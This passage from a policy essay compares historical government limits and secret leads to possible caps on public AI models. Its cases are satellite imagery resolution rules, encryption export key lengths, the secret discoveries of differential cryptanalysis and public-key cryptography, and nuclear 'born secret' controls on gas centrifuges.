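*Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security* (Richelson, 2012) recounts that the US government initially restricted civilian satellites to a resolution of 33 feet (10 meters) or worse. Its own GAMBIT 3 spy satellites, first launched in 1966, could resolve objects smaller than 2 feet (0.6 meters), according to *Declassified US Spy Satellites Reveal Rare Look*, an article on records released after the Cold War. The state's resolution was therefore more than 16 times finer, which gave it more than 250 times as much detail per area. The public could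 not calculate this gap at the time.

Foreign competition led the United States to loosen this limit. A French satellite launched in 1986 matched the 33-foot limit, and a few years later the Soviet Union began selling pictures from its military satellites, some with a resolution of about 20 feet. Congress set up a new licensing system in 1992, and in March 1994 President Clinton signed a secret directive that let American companies compete. Companies generally interpreted it as allowing images as sharp as 1 meter, and the first licenses for that resolution followed within weeks. Ikonos, a satellite Space Imaging launched in 1999, reached a resolution of 0.82 meters.

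The next ceiling was half a meter. Space Imaging's *Leading Provider of Visual Earth Information Poised to be the World’s Only* announced a license for that resolution dated December 6, 2000. The license also limited speed by requiring a 24-hour delay before delivery. Cole (2001), in *Space*, explained the delay as a way to stop an attacker from using the images to target US forces almost in real time.

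In 2014, the government lowered the resolution limit on commercial satellite images from 0.5 to 0.25 meters. The old limit was a release cap in the sense used for AI. DigitalGlobe already had two satellites with resolutions of 0.41 and 0.46 meters, but it had to degrade their images to 0.5 meters before selling them, according to *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*.

DigitalGlobe could still offer the sharper images to the government. *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing* (Vedda, 2017) quotes a 2003 presidential directive that encouraged American companies to build satellites superior to any foreign ones. The directive also let officials reserve the sharpest and fastest images for the US government and buyers it approved. The ceiling on sales therefore did not slow the state's access to better commercial technology.

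The government could also order companies to stop taking or selling images of particular places, a power called shutter control. During the war in Afghanistan, it instead bought exclusive rights to Space Imaging's pictures of the area. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* noted that this avoided the court challenge that shutter control would probably have provoked. The purchase still kept the pictures from journalists, but it gave them no government order to challenge.

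The public limit improved from 10 meters to 0.25 meters, a factor of 40. It is hard to say how much the overall gap narrowed, because the resolution of later spy satellites is still classified, apart from what a few leaked pictures reveal. In 2002, with the next generation of spy satellites in trouble, the director of central intelligence ordered government mapmakers to use commercial images as their main source. By then, commercial images were evidently good enough for a large share of official work, although they may still have been much worse for the hardest intelligence tasks.

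### Whether the image limits created foreign competitors

Vedda argues that strict American controls prompted other countries to invest in their own satellites. When President George W. Bush's administration wrote its 2003 policy, the only commercial satellites with a resolution of around 1 meter were American. Vedda's 2017 list includes existing and planned systems with that resolution or better from a dozen other countries. The list shows that the American government's control over the market had weakened, but not how many of these systems resulted from the controls, because many of the countries would have wanted reconnaissance satellites anyway.

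Radar satellites, which can see through clouds and at night, are a clearer case of American companies falling behind under a cap. NOAA acknowledged in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) that American licenses allowed a resolution no finer than 0.5 meters while foreign companies were selling images at 0.24 meters. American customers could buy the sharper images abroad, and the restriction mainly hurt American companies.

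Civilian demand put less pressure on the government to loosen limits on satellite images than on GPS. In 2002, the Congressional Research Service reported that the satellite imaging industry had yet to make a profit and still depended largely on federal purchases. Satellite companies pressed for looser limits, but they had far fewer users than GPS, which had millions who would benefit the day a limit ended.

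### The separate limit on images of Israel

In 1996, Congress set a different kind of ceiling with the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment. It allows the United States to license images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. The limit stood at 2 meters for more than two decades. NPR (2023) quoted an imagery analyst who pointed out that the law doesn't protect even US territory in this way.

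This ceiling is supposed to follow the foreign market automatically, but the Department of Commerce has to decide when foreign images are "readily and consistently available", and under that test the limit stayed the same for a long time. In October 2018, NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018) acknowledged that foreign companies were taking sharper images of Israel but kept the 2-meter limit. Very few of those images were for sale, customers had to apply for them, and the terms often barred buyers from sharing them.

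Less than two years later, the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) changed the limit to 0.4 meters. Officials had examined sample images and found that several foreign sources were selling imagery at that resolution. The permitted detail per area rose 25-fold in one step. A ceiling based on what foreign companies sell can therefore stay well behind their products for years and then rise suddenly.

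Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* reported that NOAA lifted its general resolution restrictions in August 2023, but the 0.4-meter limit for Israel still applied when war broke out that October. The 2018 findings suggest that this limit lasted so long because foreign companies that could have undercut it were restricting their own sales.

### The 2020 licensing rule

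In 2020, the United States stopped basing satellite licenses mainly on how much harm the images might do. NOAA's rule asks whether customers can already get substantially the same data elsewhere, and sorts satellite systems into three tiers:

| Tier | Who else offers the same data | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | Only the minimum that the law requires |
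| 2 | Only other US licensees | Must obey shutter control and a rule on photographing other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | As in tier 2, with possible temporary conditions |

NOAA argues that restricting an American company's tier 1 system does not protect a secret that a foreign satellite can photograph. Shutter control can still work in tier 2, because every supplier has to obey it. If a foreign company later offers the same data, officials may move the American system to tier 1.

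Under Tier 3, the most interesting tier for AI, the Defense or State Department can ask for special limits on a completely new capability. These limits normally last one year, and officials can extend them twice, by a year each time. Any further extension requires a personal request from the secretary of defense or state. NOAA says the limits give the government time to protect itself against a technology that will probably spread abroad anyway, so the ceiling gives the state a temporary head start.

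The change responded to a large increase in foreign competition. According to NOAA, there were no private imaging satellites when Congress passed the licensing law in 1992 and roughly 29 foreign systems in 2006. Over the next 14 years, foreign operators launched or planned more than 250 others. NOAA also admitted that matching each foreign advance would leave American companies "no better than tied for first place". The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*, 2020) in August 2026.

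### Key lengths in exported encryption

Computers encrypt a message by scrambling it with a key, which is a string of binary digits (bits). Someone without the key can try every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys to try.

In the 1990s, American companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed government permission to export it. For ordinary commercial software, officials generally approved keys of no more than 40 bits, a limit that did not apply to the government's own secret communications. Some companies produced a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. Officials later allowed 56 bits, the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had adopted in the 1970s.

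This ceiling had a different purpose from the other two. It limited other people's defenses to preserve the state's ability to attack them, since short encryption keys helped American intelligence agencies read foreign messages. The size of the gap depended on the National Security Agency's code-breaking power, which was secret.

In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed how weak the 56-bit limit was by finding a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it would have needed around nine days to try all 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, and about four and a half days on average to find the right one. It could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key, a length many domestic products already used, would have taken more than 10²⁰ years.

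The experiment gave a lower bound on what the National Security Agency could do, since an agency with a budget in the billions could surely do at least as well as a small nonprofit. So could many foreign governments and well-funded criminals. A limit that officials had defended on security grounds was leaving foreign customers of American companies exposed to a wide range of attackers.

A fixed key length also gets weaker over time, even if the rule stays the same. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a key loses one bit of protection in that time. Raising the limit from 40 to 56 bits would offset 24 years of this loss, but the new limit would start to weaken immediately. A capability threshold in an AI law could have the same problem if cheaper computing let users get more from the same model.

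Export controls were also easy to get around, because foreign programmers could write strong encryption from published methods. American companies lost sales to these competitors, and as online commerce grew, they wanted to offer customers everywhere the same security. In January 2000, the government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review, though it kept restrictions on exports to some countries and government buyers.

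### How long the ceilings lasted and what weakened them

The GPS limit lasted about ten years, with a break of roughly ten months for the Gulf War. The main export limits on encryption key length lasted for most of the 1990s. General limits on satellite images lasted more than four decades in total, but only because officials kept loosening them.

| Ceiling | Public level | State level | Main cause of erosion |
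|---|---|---|---|
| GPS accuracy, 1990–2000 | 100 m, or about 1 m with differential correction | 21 m specified | Workarounds and civilian demand |
| Satellite images, 1970s–2023 | 10 m, later 1, 0.5 and 0.25 m | Better than 0.6 m from 1966, later levels classified | Foreign suppliers |
| Images of Israel, since the 1990s | 2 m, then 0.4 m from 2020 | Classified | Foreign suppliers, after a long delay |
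| Exported encryption, 1990s | 40-bit keys, then 56-bit | No limit on its own keys, code-breaking secret | Foreign products, cheaper computing and online commerce |

There is no evidence in any of the three cases that the gap kept widening, as it does in the growth model. Civilians using differential correction got more accurate GPS positions than soldiers using the military signal alone. The gap in satellite images probably narrowed, though nobody outside government can confirm it. In encryption, the 1998 machine let a small private group do what had once required an intelligence agency's budget.

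These examples probably make ceilings look weaker than they are on average. Historians can study them partly because they failed or became obsolete and officials then published the numbers. Restrictions that still work may attract little attention, and secret ones may leave nothing to study. The limit on satellite images of Israel, which kept them at 2 meters for over twenty years, shows that a ceiling can hold when foreign suppliers also show restraint.

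### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

All three ceilings limited what reached civilian or foreign users. They did not stop scientists from studying atomic clocks, lenses or codes, and a company could work on a better satellite camera or cipher than it was allowed to sell. The ceilings are reasonable evidence about caps on releasing AI models, but they provide almost none about caps on training them. The Air Force restored the accuracy of civilian GPS within minutes by sending a command. Nobody could restore public AI that way after a training cap, because the stronger models would not exist.

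Workarounds would also depend on how the cap operated. Differential correction worked because GPS still carried an accurate signal under the deliberate error, and users could recover it with an outside reference. Similarly, if a company sold a powerful model with filters to block its strongest abilities, users might find ways past the filters. If the company withheld the model entirely, users would have nothing to recover. They could still combine weaker models with better tools or more computing power, but there is no reason to expect this to close the gap completely.

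The comparison with AI is closest for foreign competition. An American AI ceiling modeled on the 2020 satellite rule would rise whenever foreign developers released something better. Amodei estimates that Chinese releases are six to twelve months behind the American frontier. If public AI in the United States followed those releases while a government program kept the American pace from before the ceiling, the government would stay about 3 to 10 times ahead in time horizon. That gap is large, but it would not grow each year as it would under a frozen ceiling. This assumes that Chinese developers keep up their pace and keep publishing their models, which they might not do if they could no longer copy American ones.

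Outsiders would find an AI gap much harder to measure than the GPS gap. A surveyor with a known position could measure the civilian error directly, and the military published a specification for its own signal. Spy satellites better illustrate what the public might know about secret AI. Civilians knew the legal limit on commercial images to the centimeter, but they had to wait decades for the government to reveal what it could see in 1966. Even then, they only had to compare one number, whereas AI models differ across many abilities.

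AI differs from these earlier technologies most in how fast it improves. The old ceilings eroded over years, which was fast enough when the technology behind them improved slowly. The satellite rule's temporary conditions normally last at most three years. In the growth model, a state program with full access to internal models would build a thousandfold lead in that time. A similar restriction on AI could therefore let the state tier move much further ahead than it ever did in satellite images, even if the government ended the restriction on time.

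## Case histories of secret leads in cryptography

Foreign customers could learn from the export limits of the 1990s how long a key they could buy, but not what the NSA knew about breaking ciphers. Participants in two secret discoveries, one at IBM and one at a British intelligence agency, have since published accounts of them. The dates show how long each group stayed ahead of open science and how long everyone else took to find out about its lead.

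### Why governments had the field nearly to themselves

A cipher is a method for scrambling a message with a key. Code-breaking research, or cryptanalysis, looks for weaknesses that let an attacker recover the key or the message with far less work than trying every key. Cipher designers need the same research because they cannot fix weaknesses they don't know about.

In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of classified lectures for new NSA staff, Boak (1981) wrote that the agency had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970. Most commercial cipher machines came from overseas, particularly Switzerland, and researchers published little about advanced code-breaking. Schneier, a cryptographer who designed ciphers, wrote in *The Legacy of DES* (2004) that no professors taught cryptography and no conferences covered it. Martin Hellman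 of Stanford University recalled in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that when he took up the subject around 1970, most of his colleagues told him he was crazy to compete with an agency that had spent heavily on it for decades. They also told him the government would classify anything good he found.

### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became DES, which the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. IBM published the full algorithm but not the reasons for its design. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explained them. Coppersmith had been on the design team and warned readers that he had strong opinions about the cipher.

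DES scrambles a 64-bit message in 16 rounds. In each round, eight lookup tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. DES mixes bits of the secret key into each table's input, so an attacker who tries to follow one message through the rounds soon loses track of it.

Differential cryptanalysis avoids this problem by following the difference between two messages. DES combines key bits with message bits through an operation called XOR (⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If *a* and *b* are the corresponding parts of two messages and *k* is the part of the key that enters there, then

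(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference entering an S-box without knowing the key. The output difference is harder to predict, but some values are more common than others. For example, 32 pairs of inputs to the first S-box have the difference 110100. If the output differences were spread evenly, each of the 16 possible values would occur for two of those pairs, but 0010 occurs for eight, so an attacker who guesses 0010 will be right a quarter of the time.

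The attacker chains such predictions together through the rounds and has the target machine encrypt huge numbers of message pairs with the right starting difference. Eventually one pair is likely to follow the predicted path all the way, and its encrypted output reveals bits of the key.

IBM's team chose the tables and the connections between them to make these bets as poor as possible. The attacker's best remaining path had a probability of 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234, for every two rounds. The attack has to survive about 12 rounds this way, so the chance for one pair is

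(1/234)⁶ ≈ 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

The cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later estimated that they would need the same number of messages. The attacker would also have to get the machine holding the secret key to encrypt all of them, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

IBM's designers knew about the attack by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, they kept quiet about it because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the American advantage over other countries. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), IBM said at a government workshop in September 1977 that the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information that had come up while the agency was testing the cipher. IBM was withholding the reason the cipher was strong, but many people suspected it was hiding a weakness that let the NSA read messages.

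Researchers working in the open found the attack in stages. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher in 1988, Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Coppersmith says the team knew of the attack by 1974, so the secret lead lasted about 16 years, or 14 if den Boer's partial result ended it. It could have been longer if the team knew before 1974. For most of that time, anyone could study the finished DES. Hellman and others had worked out several of the design rules from its tables by 1976, but the attack those rules were meant to resist stayed out of the open literature for another 12 years.

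### Whether the DES lead belonged to the state

The DES case is weaker evidence of a state lead than it first appears, because Coppersmith describes the knowledge as IBM's and does not say whether the NSA already had it. The Senate committee's staff concluded that IBM had invented the cipher and that the NSA had only "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. Even if the NSA had known for years, a company team made the same discovery soon after taking up the problem. The 16-year gap was between open researchers and a small group of insiders at a company and an agency.

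The case is closer to a release cap on AI than to a secret government laboratory. IBM made a discovery, and when officials learned of it, they only had to ask the company to keep it secret. IBM had little reason to refuse, because it could sell the cipher without explaining it.

The insiders' knowledge also had limits. In the early 1990s, Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that needed less text and did not require the attacker to choose the messages. A stricter design rule would have made DES more resistant to it, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had no such rule. Either the NSA did not know of the attack in the 1970s or it chose not to tell IBM.

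The NSA also had more money than outsiders. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), a history of the dispute in Stanford's alumni magazine, cites declassified NSA records in reporting that the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA from 1977, later explained that the aim was to protect companies from competitors but not from a country making a dedicated effort to break the cipher. DES was therefore strong against a secret mathematical attack but deliberately weaker against trying every key, which was expensive but widely understood.

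### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Traditional ciphers require both sides to have the same secret key in advance, so in the 1960s armed forces had to produce, deliver and guard huge numbers of keys. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, at first thought this was unavoidable. He reasoned that without a shared key, the recipient would know nothing an eavesdropper didn't, so the eavesdropper could read any message the recipient could.

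Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* (1987) that a wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. Its unknown author proposed that the recipient of a phone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient could subtract it, having made it. Ellis realized that the recipient could help encrypt the message, and in January 1970 he proved in a secret report that such a system was possible in principle. His proof relied on tables too large to use in practice, and he left the search for a practical version to colleagues who were better at number theory.

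Clifford Cocks found a method of public-key encryption in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large primes and publishes the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Decrypting it requires the primes, and nobody knew a practical way to recover them from a large enough product. The method is essentially the one now called RSA, after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who developed it independently at MIT in 1977.

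Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, devised a way for two people to create a shared key over an open line. They publicly agree on a base *x* and a modulus *q*, and each chooses a secret number, *a* or *b*. One sends the remainder of *x*ᵃ after division by *q*, and the other sends the remainder of *x*ᵇ. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power and takes the remainder again, which gives them both the remainder of *x*ᵃᵇ. With *x* = 3, *q* = 17 and secret numbers 6 and 7, they send 15 and 11 and both obtain 8. An eavesdropper who sees 15 and 11 needs one of the secret numbers to compute 8, and finding one is extremely hard when the modulus is hundreds of digits long.

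Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie proposed the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976 and published this key exchange that November. GCHQ was almost six and a half years ahead on the concept and about three years and four months ahead on RSA. Its lead on the key exchange is less certain. Williamson wrote it up in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper, though Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier. His first report on a related method dates from January 1974, so the lead was probably less than three years.

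GCHQ revealed the work in December 1997. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who studied government encryption policy, told a mailing list that Ellis's account was the most interesting paper he had seen in a while (Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*). Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery independently, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported, although an agency claiming credit for somebody else's famous invention 20 years later invites suspicion. There is also a record from October 1976, when NSA official Andrew Arenth compared Diffie and Hellman's work with the earlier British papers in an internal memo, according to NSA historian Bomgardner's article *Non-Secret Encryption*.

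### Why the state made little use of its lead

Britain is not known to have built any device based on its secret lead before the open discovery. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that armed forces had little need for public-key cryptography. They pass keys down a chain of command, and a soldier rarely has to send a secret message to a stranger. Businesses and private citizens do so constantly, and this is the problem the technology solves best. The first military device to use it, a secure telephone called the STU-III, appeared only in the 1980s.

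Ellis says his work started with the problem of managing keys, so Schneier goes too far when he says that GCHQ did not see the idea as a solution to it. A better explanation is that insiders saw the possible benefit but thought the drawbacks outweighed it. Boak, writing 11 years after Ellis's proof, listed the NSA's objections. The arithmetic was complex, a key might need about 1,000 bits, and one transmission error would ruin a whole message. Senders could not decrypt their own messages to check them, and an impostor could supply a false key and pretend to be anyone. Boak concluded that the NSA was not ready to accept the idea as "a wave of the future", though it might help small groups resupply their ordinary keys.

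Most of these objections weakened as computers became cheaper. Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper had already given part of the answer to the problem of impostors. It introduced digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, and Schneier says the idea had not occurred to GCHQ. Researchers who published openly had commercial users in mind, and their work later made secure internet payments possible. GCHQ's lead of a few years gave Britain almost no practical advantage.

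An AI lead might be easier to use, because an agency with a stronger model could apply it to many existing tasks at once, without waiting for new equipment or persuading every correspondent to adopt it. But the British case suggests that a lead in knowledge may not bring an equal lead in power, particularly if the people who would benefit most are outside the secret organization.

### The NSA's attempts to restrain open research

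Corrigan-Gibbs reported that the NSA regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified even though its inventors had never seen classified material. British insiders had underestimated Diffie and Hellman. In July 1976, Ellis wrote in a secret paper that the two had little idea how to turn their concept into a working system, but they had one within about a month.

Boak wrote that people at the agency generally agreed that open research would help foreign governments protect their messages, the objection Kantrowitz later discussed. He considered it a less likely danger that somebody would publish a working attack on American ciphers.

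In July 1977, NSA employee Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, that articles on encryption might violate arms export rules. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Meyer had written on his own initiative and that the government had not harassed scientists. It also said that uncertainty from vague rules did not help creative research. Hellman's university thought he could legally continue, but its lawyer advised against letting graduate students present their work at a conference that October. Two of them stood on stage while Hellman gave their talks.

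Inman then tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, modeled on the one for atomic secrets, but the proposal had no political support. He settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent papers to the NSA before publishing them. The system lasted about a decade and broke down as civilian uses for encryption grew.

The government could also influence the field through research funding, because it supplied most of the money for open cryptography. The NSA reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation and approved the one that paid for Rivest's work on RSA because its wording was too general to reveal the threat. Officials who want to prevent a discovery have to recognize it in a proposal, and Boak conceded that it was hard to distinguish cryptography from other mathematics.

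Inman later said that people adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he had expected, so they damaged intelligence gathering less than he had feared. Most of the records needed to check his assessment are secret.

### The dispute over the NSA's later lead

In 2004, Schneier estimated that the NSA had been two decades ahead of open research in the 1970s and that the lead had perhaps shrunk to a couple of years. He based the two decades on how long academics took to realize that changes he attributes to the NSA had made DES stronger. If the lead ended in 1990, when Murphy published the attack those changes protected against, it lasted 16 years. By Coppersmith's account, knowledge of the attack was at least as much IBM's as the NSA's.

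Schneier's evidence that the NSA's lead later narrowed came from the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), an NSA design that produces a short fingerprint of a file. In 1999, academics found a weakness that the NSA said it had discovered only four years earlier. In 2004, they found weaknesses in the improved version, and Schneier believed the NSA had not known about them. He could not confirm this, because the agency might have known and kept quiet.

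Blaze (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, found mixed evidence. DES and Skipjack, a cipher the NSA designed in secret, had withstood attacks that outsiders discovered much later, which suggested great skill. But SHA's early problems and flaws in Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones, suggested the NSA's tools were not much better than anyone else's. Blaze also examined a partly censored 1989 NSA paper that presented a debate over sharing cryptographic knowledge with other countries. Even the side opposed to sharing seemed to believe the agency's mathematical advantage was shrinking, and relied instead on the gap between what researchers knew and what people actually used. Blaze suspected the NSA remained far ahead in areas with little civilian research, such as decoding unknown radio signals.

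Estimates in an online forum discussion of Kantrowitz's essay ranged much more widely. One participant put the NSA roughly 30 years ahead, citing DES, public-key cryptography and a hidden weakness in a random-number generator that the agency had promoted. Another offered to bet against this at 15 to 1, and thought a general lead of 3 years might be plausible, or 10 years in a narrow and neglected area. The evidence better supports the skeptic, since outsiders spotted the flaw in the random-number generator almost immediately, and the leads in the two well-documented cases ran from a few months to about 16 years. GCHQ kept Ellis's proof secret for nearly 28 years, the longest interval in either history, but its lead was shorter.

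None of this rules out a larger lead today. Bernstein (2022), a cryptographer, pointed out that an agency can stay ahead by hiring the people who might otherwise publish its secrets. His example was Coppersmith, who had moved about 20 years earlier to IDA, a research organization that works for the NSA. Each recruit strengthens the secret program and weakens the open one. Outsiders can estimate what a large computing budget would let an agency decrypt, as researchers did for the NSA in 2015, but in doing so they assume that the agency's mathematics is no better than their own.

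### When leads closed and when outsiders learned of them

| Discovery | Known in secret | Found openly | Length of lead | Secret work disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988–1990 | At least 14 to 16 years | 1994 |
| Public-key concept | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | December 1997 |
| RSA method | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | December 1997 |
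| Key exchange | Between 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to almost 3 years | December 1997 |

In every row, the lead had ended before outsiders learned it existed, by about 4 years for differential cryptanalysis and more than 20 for GCHQ's work. A lead ends when an outsider makes the same discovery, but the secret group decides when to disclose its own work, and it has reasons to wait. Ellis wrote that officials normally allow disclosure only once secrecy clearly has no further benefit. Admitting to an old discovery also helps rivals judge what else the agency may know. Boak gave similar reasons for refusing to say whether the NSA could break DES, since a "no" would reveal an upper limit on its abilities and a "yes" a lower one, and both limits were secret.

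Outsiders had no way to measure each lead while it lasted. When Diffie took Ellis to a pub in 1982 and asked him how he had come to invent public-key cryptography, Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it.

Open researchers closed these leads because they could work on the same problems with little more than paper and modest computers. A release cap on AI would prevent academics from studying the strongest models, although they could still publish new methods and test them on smaller ones. A training cap would forbid the experiments needed to catch up, so secret leads in AI could last much longer than those in cryptography did. It would also prevent the kind of independent discoveries that eventually showed how long the cryptography leads had been.

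### Selection bias in the known cases

Historians can measure a lead only if outsiders have caught up and someone has disclosed the earlier secret work, so long leads are less likely to appear in the record. Suppose an agency made a batch of discoveries in 1990, and open researchers would need 5 years to match half of them and 50 years to match the rest. A study of the known cases in 2026 would find only 5-year leads, even if the agency had declassified everything that others had matched. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh, who interviewed two of GCHQ's cryptographers, noted that government secrecy still hides the work of other cryptographers.

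Pride biases the record in the opposite direction, because an agency gains prestige by revealing that it invented something famous first and gains nothing by listing the ideas it missed. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* reported that GCHQ released two of Ellis's original papers in 2016 to accompany a speech its director gave at MIT. Ellis did admit that GCHQ had not anticipated one family of public-key ciphers, based on a puzzle about packing a knapsack, but those ciphers turned out to be weak, so the admission did little harm to the agency's prestige. Outsiders cannot calculate how far the two biases cancel. The record shows that a secret lead of 16 years is possible in a mathematical field, but it gives no reliable average or upper limit.

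## Case histories of fusion, telescope optics and biology under secrecy

Cryptographers doing open research caught up with IBM and GCHQ because nobody could stop them from working on the same problems. The US government claimed the legal power to control private nuclear research and applied that claim to companies. Astronomers were free to work on telescope optics but did not know that the military had already done much of what they were attempting. In biology, scientists voluntarily postponed some experiments while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a weapons program.

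### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Unlike most official secrets, American nuclear secrets don't require an official to decide to classify them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate energy, unless the government has released the data. Congress kept the definition almost unchanged in the 1954 act. Under the government's interpretation, it is a crime for a physicist to share a bomb design, even one worked out without ever seeing a government file. Lawyers call such information "born classified" or "born secret", and some people have proposed similar treatment for AI research.

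*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) includes a history of the rule by Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian. In 1946, the government controlled nearly all nuclear research, so Congress never clearly said whether the rule covered private work. The attorney general wrote the following year that it probably did and suggested an amendment to remove any doubt, but Congress did not pass one. During the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear program, avoided the problem by putting every company that used its data under a contract or an access agreement.

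The rule's best-known court test came in 1979, when the government obtained an order that stopped *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government did not argue that the author, Howard Morland, had seen classified documents. The judge accepted that some of the information was public, but said the article contained concepts he could not find elsewhere. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the principle. The magazine's defense cost about $250,000. Representative Paul McCloskey complained in the committee's report that officials were using the threat of prosecution to "cow scientists" while conceding that a prosecution would probably fail.

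In April 1940, American physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing results that might help Germany. Two years later, the young Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and other leading names had disappeared from the journals. He concluded that the United States had made its nuclear research secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. If well-known AI researchers stopped publishing after a ceiling on public AI, foreign governments and the American public could similarly conclude that the United States had a secret program.

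### Private work on gas centrifuges

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, but power reactors of the time needed 2 to 4 percent. The government's plants enriched uranium by pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. A gas centrifuge instead spins the gas in a cylinder, so the heavier molecules collect near the wall.

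Abajian and Fishman, in *Supplying enriched uranium*, compared the two methods by their separation factor α, the amount by which one step multiplies the ratio of light to heavy uranium. It was 1.0043 for a barrier and between 1.1 and 1.2 for an early centrifuge. Going from 0.7 to 3 percent uranium-235 raises the ratio about 4.4-fold, so the minimum number of steps is

*n* = ln 4.4 ÷ ln α.

That gives about 345 steps with barriers and roughly 8 to 16 with centrifuges. Each centrifuge handles very little gas, so a plant needs many of them side by side, but the plant uses only 10 to 15 percent as much electricity as a barrier plant. These advantages also made centrifuges suitable for a hidden bomb program. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), the AEC warned that building a secret plant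 would "not be too difficult".

The modern centrifuge reached the United States through Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had developed it in the Soviet Union and repeated his work at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. His report was the last unclassified American publication on the technology. When several companies asked to start their own centrifuge research in 1960, the AEC did not want to refuse, because European companies were already doing such research. It decided to issue permits that gave companies access to its data in return for their results. The following year, it applied the same terms even to companies that did not want government data.

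Meanwhile, the AEC paid Union Carbide and the Garrett Corporation to improve Zippe's machine. In less than ten years, they built centrifuges 100 times as productive, according to *The American Gas Centrifuge* (Waters, 2003), a history by the chief scientist of the company that later took over the technology. A hundredfold increase in ten years is a doubling about every 18 months. By 1964, the AEC's contractors were so far ahead of private industry that AEC staff proposed cutting off private companies' access to government data.

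The AEC also drafted a regulation asserting control over nuclear research by anyone, including people with no connection to the government. A Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress had intended such a drastic power, and the New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile". The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the rule would censor speech in advance. After five years of revisions, the AEC set the draft aside in 1969.

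The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) stopped private work on gas centrifuges. *The Centrifuge Conundrum (1964/1968)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces a November 1968 diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman. An industry representative had told him that the "suppression of industrial work on gas centrifuge" was contrary to the American way of doing business. That same day, Seaborg and most of the other commissioners ordered a study of looser secrecy because Europe and Japan were developing the technology on their own.

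In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pool their centrifuge research, and by 1973 they were building three pilot plants. The US government changed its mind in about 1971 and asked private industry to build the country's next enrichment plants. It gave seven companies access to its secrets, but two years later none had committed to building a plant. Abajian and Fishman, executives of Electro-Nucleonics, one of the seven companies, blamed the delay partly on classification, which still kept detailed cost figures from the industry. Their position gave them a reason to blame the government, but companies that had been shut out of a technology could hardly have been ready to invest billions in it.

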